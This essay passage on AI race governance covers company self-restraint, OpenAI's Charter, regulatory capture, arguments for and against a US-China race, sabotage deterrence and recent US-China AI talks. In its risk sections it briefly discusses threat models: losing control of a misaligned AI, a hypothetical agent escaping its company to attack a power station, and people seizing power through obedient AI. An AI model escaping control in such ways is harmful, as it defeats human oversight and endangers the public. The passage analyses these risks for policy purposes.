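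The utilities had a strong reason to police one another, since a second meltdown anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees called them hostages of each other. AI companies are in a similar position if one company's accident could lead to a ban on all of them or a catastrophe that harms everyone. But most utilities had regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by helping another plant. An AI company that teaches a rival to avoid accidents may lose sales to it. INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential, which encourages candour but requires the public to trust it, and it was backed by a regulator that could close a plant.

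OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, is bolder than either precedent. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. If every developer made and kept such a promise, there would be no race in the last stage of development, because the second company would help make the first one's AI safe instead of trying to overtake it.

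But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival's values are good enough and whether the rival is close enough to success. The Charter suggests a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger, a forecast no outsider can check. Nobody faces a penalty if OpenAI decides that the condition has not been met. And a company that has raised money from investors who expect it to win has a strong incentive to find fault with its rival's values. If OpenAI negotiated its withdrawal with a competitor, a court might treat the agreement as two rivals dividing up a market.

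The clause also fits badly with OpenAI's more recent wish for many companies to succeed, since only one project would be left if everyone joined the leader. Shared limits seem a better aim than the Charter's merger of efforts because they would reduce the danger of a race while leaving several companies in business.

### Would the companies be writing their own rules?

When the chief executives endorsed pacing, the investor and former Trump official David Sacks dared them to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "this was just another bid for regulatory capture". He meant that large companies often welcome rules they can afford and smaller competitors can't. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, made the same complaint about Amodei's second essay, saying that companies with many lawyers would write the rules and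 shut others out.

In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) feared that AI companies would get a weak federal law that also stopped states from passing stronger ones. To show why this is a reasonable fear, they recall what happened when campaigners wanted to ban the police from using facial recognition. Several technology companies switched from opposing regulation to supporting it, and Washington State passed a Microsoft-backed law with optional audits and no ban.

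Amodei's outline avoids part of that danger, because he wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. It would also exempt small developers until they reached the frontier. A newcomer that got there would face heavy costs, but so would its established rivals. The waiting period might even help the newcomer if it applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own 14-day version does. The leader would then wait most often while others had time to catch up, so a company that wanted to lock in its lead would be unlikely to choose such a rule.

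Sacks's test is fair, and Anthropic has taken some steps alone, but a company can follow a rule voluntarily while still hoping the rule will ruin a competitor. The details of a rule matter more than the motives of the companies that support it. Legislators could let independent scientists set the thresholds, publish every meeting with the companies, and pay for the testing of smaller developers' models. They could also refuse to adopt any company's own framework as the legal standard.

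Others object that the companies are asking for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. A ban would remove the careless company's advantage more thoroughly than a waiting period, at least within the United States, but someone would still have to define "too powerful", find out who had broken the ban, and stop them.

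Le Pogam's stronger objection is that Amodei spends pages on making AI trustworthy but none on the officials who could switch it off. A government that can block a model can also favour a friendly company, or delay a company whose chatbot criticises the president. The industry might capture the responsible agency under one administration, and the next administration might use that agency against the industry.

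This is a reason to limit the agency's power. It could have authority over a short list of catastrophic dangers and none over models' political output. The law could require it to give written reasons for its decisions, let courts overturn them quickly, and end its powers after a few years unless Congress renewed them. A secret test and a published threshold would also leave officials less room for favouritism than a general power to decide whether a model is safe.

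Leaving the matter to the companies would also concentrate power, because voters couldn't reverse an agreement among a few chief executives.

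## Does rivalry between the United States and China justify racing?

An American agency could slow OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would have no authority over DeepSeek or Alibaba. Many people in Washington therefore think that rules that slow American companies would give China the lead.

### The case for racing

Suppose within a few years AI can do the work of the best scientists, engineers and military planners. A country with such AI could design new weapons, break into its enemies' computers and grow its economy faster than theirs. If China's government got there first, it could extend the censorship and surveillance it uses at home to other countries, and nobody might be strong enough to stop it. On this view, an American company that spends six extra months on testing reduces the danger from its own AI but increases the danger that China gets there first, which may be worse.

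The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its July 2025 AI Action Plan. It compared the contest to the space race and called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win". In September 2026 President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for racing at length in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

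Amodei holds a qualified version of this view. In 2024 he wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". In November 2026 he still wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and gave this as a reason against pausing. But he also wants American companies to slow down, and wants the government to work with China on safety while continuing to restrict chip exports. He therefore treats part of the American lead as something the country can give up to be more cautious.

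*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind the case for racing: very powerful AI is feasible soon, it would let its owner dominate everyone else, it matters enormously who that owner is, and some rival is racing or soon will be. If the fourth is false, there is no urgent need to race, even if the first three are true.

### How much caution could the lead pay for?

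Trump says the United States is leading China "by a lot". Epoch AI estimates that the lead has averaged seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap may be much wider in chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, though he was defending the government's chip policy at the time.

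We can compare these leads with the 60-to-90-day waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to impose. If the AI Futures Project's estimates of the resulting delays are right and China keeps to its present pace, this much of the lead will remain:

| American lead today | When AI can fully automate AI research | When AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months | Between half a month ahead and a month behind |
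| 7 months | 5 months | 2 to 3.5 months |
| 14 months | 12 months | 9 to 10.5 months |

These figures are rough, but they suggest that the United States could probably adopt Amodei's rule and stay ahead, so it is wrong to assume that every delay would put China ahead. Someone who favours racing can reply that two months is a thin margin if AI is about to improve itself, because a small lead might then become decisive.

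### Is China running towards the same goal?

In 2017 the Chinese government announced that it wanted China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan, from August 2025, is mostly about getting people to use AI. The plan covers industry, science, consumer goods, public services and government, and aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A country with these goals needs cheap models that are good enough for a factory or a hospital more than it needs the first superintelligence.

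According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence on its investment showed that it was racing to AGI. He also argued that talk of a race creates mistrust, which makes cooperation harder. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still thought that China did not "yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

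This evidence has limits, because a secret military project wouldn't appear in a published plan and some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the American Enterprise Institute used his announcement to argue that a one-sided American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. If Alibaba got close to superintelligence, the Chinese government could take over the project.

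Wide use of AI can also make a country more powerful. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the Chinese army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. But if power comes mainly from using AI throughout the economy and the army, a country gains little by releasing its best model a few months earlier with less testing. It would do better to help its businesses and soldiers make good use of the models they already have.

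### Would racing bring the rival closer?

American companies would find it hard to keep a lead they gained by hurrying, because China might steal their models' weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale for AI companies, on which only level five can withstand the best-funded government hackers. They say people generally put the companies at level two or three, and no quick fix would get them to level four or five within a few months.

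Racing may also persuade China's leaders to race, as Arbel and Tokson warned. The strength of this effect is hard to know, because Chinese leaders can see what American models do regardless of what Washington says. A huge government project would probably alarm them more than a slogan would.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that stopping the theft would not fully solve the problem. Chinese spies who copy the work would let China keep up, but if they can't copy it, China may fear permanent defeat and attack the project before it is finished. Some of the best researchers might also refuse to work under the constant surveillance that security would require, and concentrating the project in a few secure buildings would make it easier to bomb. Even the original Manhattan Project leaked important secrets to the Soviet Union.

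### Would racing be in America's own interest?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country shouldn't race even if it cares only about itself. They think people who favour racing underestimate its risks, overestimate its benefits and neglect the alternatives.

The risks include losing control of a misaligned AI, but solving alignment would leave at least four others. Someone could use an obedient AI to seize power. A rival could start a war to prevent its own defeat. Rapid changes could add up until society broke down. People could also hand over so many decisions to AI that they lost control without any single failure. If each of these five risks carried an independent 4% chance of catastrophe, the total chance would be about 18%, and perfect alignment would reduce it only to about 15%.

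Racing also makes safety research less useful. If AI improves twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one replaces it. Much of their work is finding out when a model is too dangerous to use, which doesn't help a developer that feels unable to stop. Other precautions need new laws or treaties, and better models can do little to make legislators agree on them.

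The benefits of winning the race may be smaller than they look because a country probably needs a very large lead in AI to dominate a nuclear power. Being one generation ahead might give it better drones and hackers, but its rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. If AI improved fast enough to create a larger lead, the country would also be more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case neither country would win.

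This argument is weakest on what a country should do if its rival races anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum score the outcomes for a country as 3 if neither side races, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if only its rival does. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these scores, racing never leaves a country worse off, and it leaves the country better off if its rival also races, so even a slight doubt about the rival is a reason to race. They could reply that extinction may be far worse than domination by a rival, in which case the score for mutual racing should be lower. They rely mainly on a second reply, that a country can influence what its rival does.

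### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to build superintelligence would be extremely dangerous for the country that started it if the racers' own assumptions are true. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this.

A country about to lose its nuclear deterrent might well attack. The country leading the AI race could avoid this only if its rival didn't understand the danger, didn't know how close the leader was, or thought it could still win. But a rival that didn't understand the danger wouldn't be racing, and the project would be hard to hide because of the electricity and chips it would use. If the rival thought it could still win, the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

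Even without a war, losing control of an AI that could defeat every army would be extremely dangerous. If its owners kept control, a few officials or executives could use it to take over the United States and end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

A defender of racing can reply that the United States could benefit from winning without dominating the world. An AI that greatly improved American cyber defences, for example, would be valuable and would hardly drive China to start a war. This seems right, but a smaller benefit justifies only smaller risks. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can try to keep a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

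They may also exaggerate the risk of war. Rendall and colleagues expect many politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues would worry more if one country's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly, or during a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

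Katzke and Futerman argue against racing, but they also give the best example in its favor. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. Suppose it also regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction. It would then choose to build, because that is the smaller risk. An agreement that cut China's chance of building superintelligence to 5% would reverse that decision.

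The decision also depends on treating domination and extinction as equally bad. Suppose China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. If the United States held back, the risk of extinction would be 2% and the risk of Chinese domination 18%. If it went ahead, the risk of extinction would be 10%. Holding back would then be better if extinction were more than 2.25 times as bad as domination, even without an agreement. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave extinction far more weight than that. Some scientists had worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, and he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

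*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* presents a model in which a country that is well ahead may prefer to pause because it will probably win anyway. The country behind may still race, because cutting safety is its only chance to catch up. A large American lead therefore lowers the risk that the United States would lose the race by being cautious, but it doesn't make China cautious.

### Chips, sabotage or a treaty

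Export controls could allow more caution by slowing China down. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the limits on advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. The best Nvidia chip that China can buy with a licence is the H200, and Bessent said China was ordering few of them because it was trying to develop its own. If China succeeds, the controls will have slowed it for a while but also helped to create an industry that makes them useless.

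The controls also make AI safer only if American companies use the extra time for safety. If the controls lengthen the lead from seven months to 12 and the companies spend those five months building stronger models, they won't have made anyone more careful. Amodei's combination of chip controls and a slower pace is consistent with this. Bessent wants the companies to stay at the frontier because he thinks they are the best defence against cyberattacks that use Chinese models. That is a reason to give defenders good models early, which a company can often do while it is still testing them before general release.

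*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to build superintelligence, others would sabotage the project, first in secret, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort with strikes on its data centres. Each country would know this and so wouldn't try.

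Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such threats might delay a dangerous project, but doubt that they would work for long. Researchers would keep finding ways to train models with fewer chips, until they no longer needed data centres large enough to target. If companies learned to resist cyberattacks, missiles would be the only way left to attack a project. A government could also bomb a building that it wrongly believed housed a forbidden project. But a race could lead to nuclear war too, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say which danger is greater.

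An agreement with inspections would reduce the danger more directly. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles and eventually let each other's inspectors check, although they regarded each other as mortal enemies. Katzke and Futerman think that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project apart from ordinary AI. This may be too optimistic, because the same data centre can serve customers and train the next model. AI capabilities are also much harder to count than missiles, but inspectors could more easily monitor large groups of chips and their electricity use, and check whether a major training run was under way.

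Countries would also need a way to punish cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point, but say few concrete proposals would be strong enough. Nobody has yet shown that either a treaty or sabotage would work, but a failed inspection is less likely to start a war than a missile strike.

### Is slowing down at home enough?

The AI Futures Project thinks Amodei relies too much on a slowdown within the United States. Lifland reads him as suggesting that the right choices could make the risk very small with little help from other countries. If safety requires many years of slower development, and China is months behind, a slowdown in the United States alone can't provide those years.

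Lifland's group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China proved determined to race no matter what it was offered, the group thinks the United States should resume development "as slowly as possible without losing" while trying to slow China down.

Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he isn't against international agreements, and cooperation with China was the third step of the plan he published in September. He and supporters of a pause disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. If an extra year or two is enough, the United States might gain much of that time from its lead and tighter chip controls. If safety takes ten years, no plausible lead is long enough and an agreement with China is essential. A pause before negotiations could weaken America's position,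 since Chinese officials would have less reason to offer anything in return for restraint they were already getting. But an American government that refused to slow down at all would struggle to persuade them that it wanted a deal.

Even the fallback plan, in which a country goes as slowly as it can without losing, differs from racing. The country will use any spare lead for safety instead of trying to increase it.

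### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. After Xi's state visit to Washington that month, both governments announced further talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans call the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese call it AI.

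If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese power station, American officials could use such a channel to explain that it was an accident before China retaliated. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported in mid-November that public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

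Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Such an exchange could matter more in the long run, because governments can't limit dangerous models unless they agree on how to recognise them.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI must not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA points out that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would work. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua,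 China's state news agency, said only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

*Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reported that after the trip Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". At the summit he had also promised to oppose any "globalist regulation" that would stifle the technology. The governments scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

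Nothing the two governments have announced limits how fast either country develops AI, and Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". But the talks are evidence against the view that China would never discuss the dangers, and the governments have agreed on something while competing as hard as before.

### When a company makes the argument

The national-security argument is weaker when a company uses it to justify its own pace, because the company's closest competitors are usually American. Suppose three American companies are seven, six and five months ahead of China. If the first waits for two months and the others carry on, it loses first place, but the American lead only falls from seven months to six. The lead falls by two months only if the second company waits too.

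An executive who says "we can't slow down because of China" may therefore mean that the company can't slow down because of OpenAI or Google. The argument does give Americans a reason to worry about a long pause by all their frontier companies at once. Such a pause is a question for the government, which can negotiate with China, restrict chips and make every American company follow the same rule.

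Companies are also tempted to use the argument whenever a rule would cost them money. OpenAI, for example, has argued that restrictions on the use of copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China. That may be true, but OpenAI would also benefit from not having to pay authors, which is a reason to be suspicious of the claim.

If a company is acting for national security, it should make its models very difficult to steal, even if that slows its researchers down. It should support chip controls that reduce its own sales or raise its suppliers' prices. It should also accept a limit on the speed of AI development that applies to all American companies and keeps the country ahead of China. Such a limit would take away the company's chance to beat its American rivals but would reduce the country's lead only a little. Amodei meets this last condition in principle, because he has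 asked for a law of this kind. A company that opposes any such limit, however far behind China is, must have some other reason to hurry.
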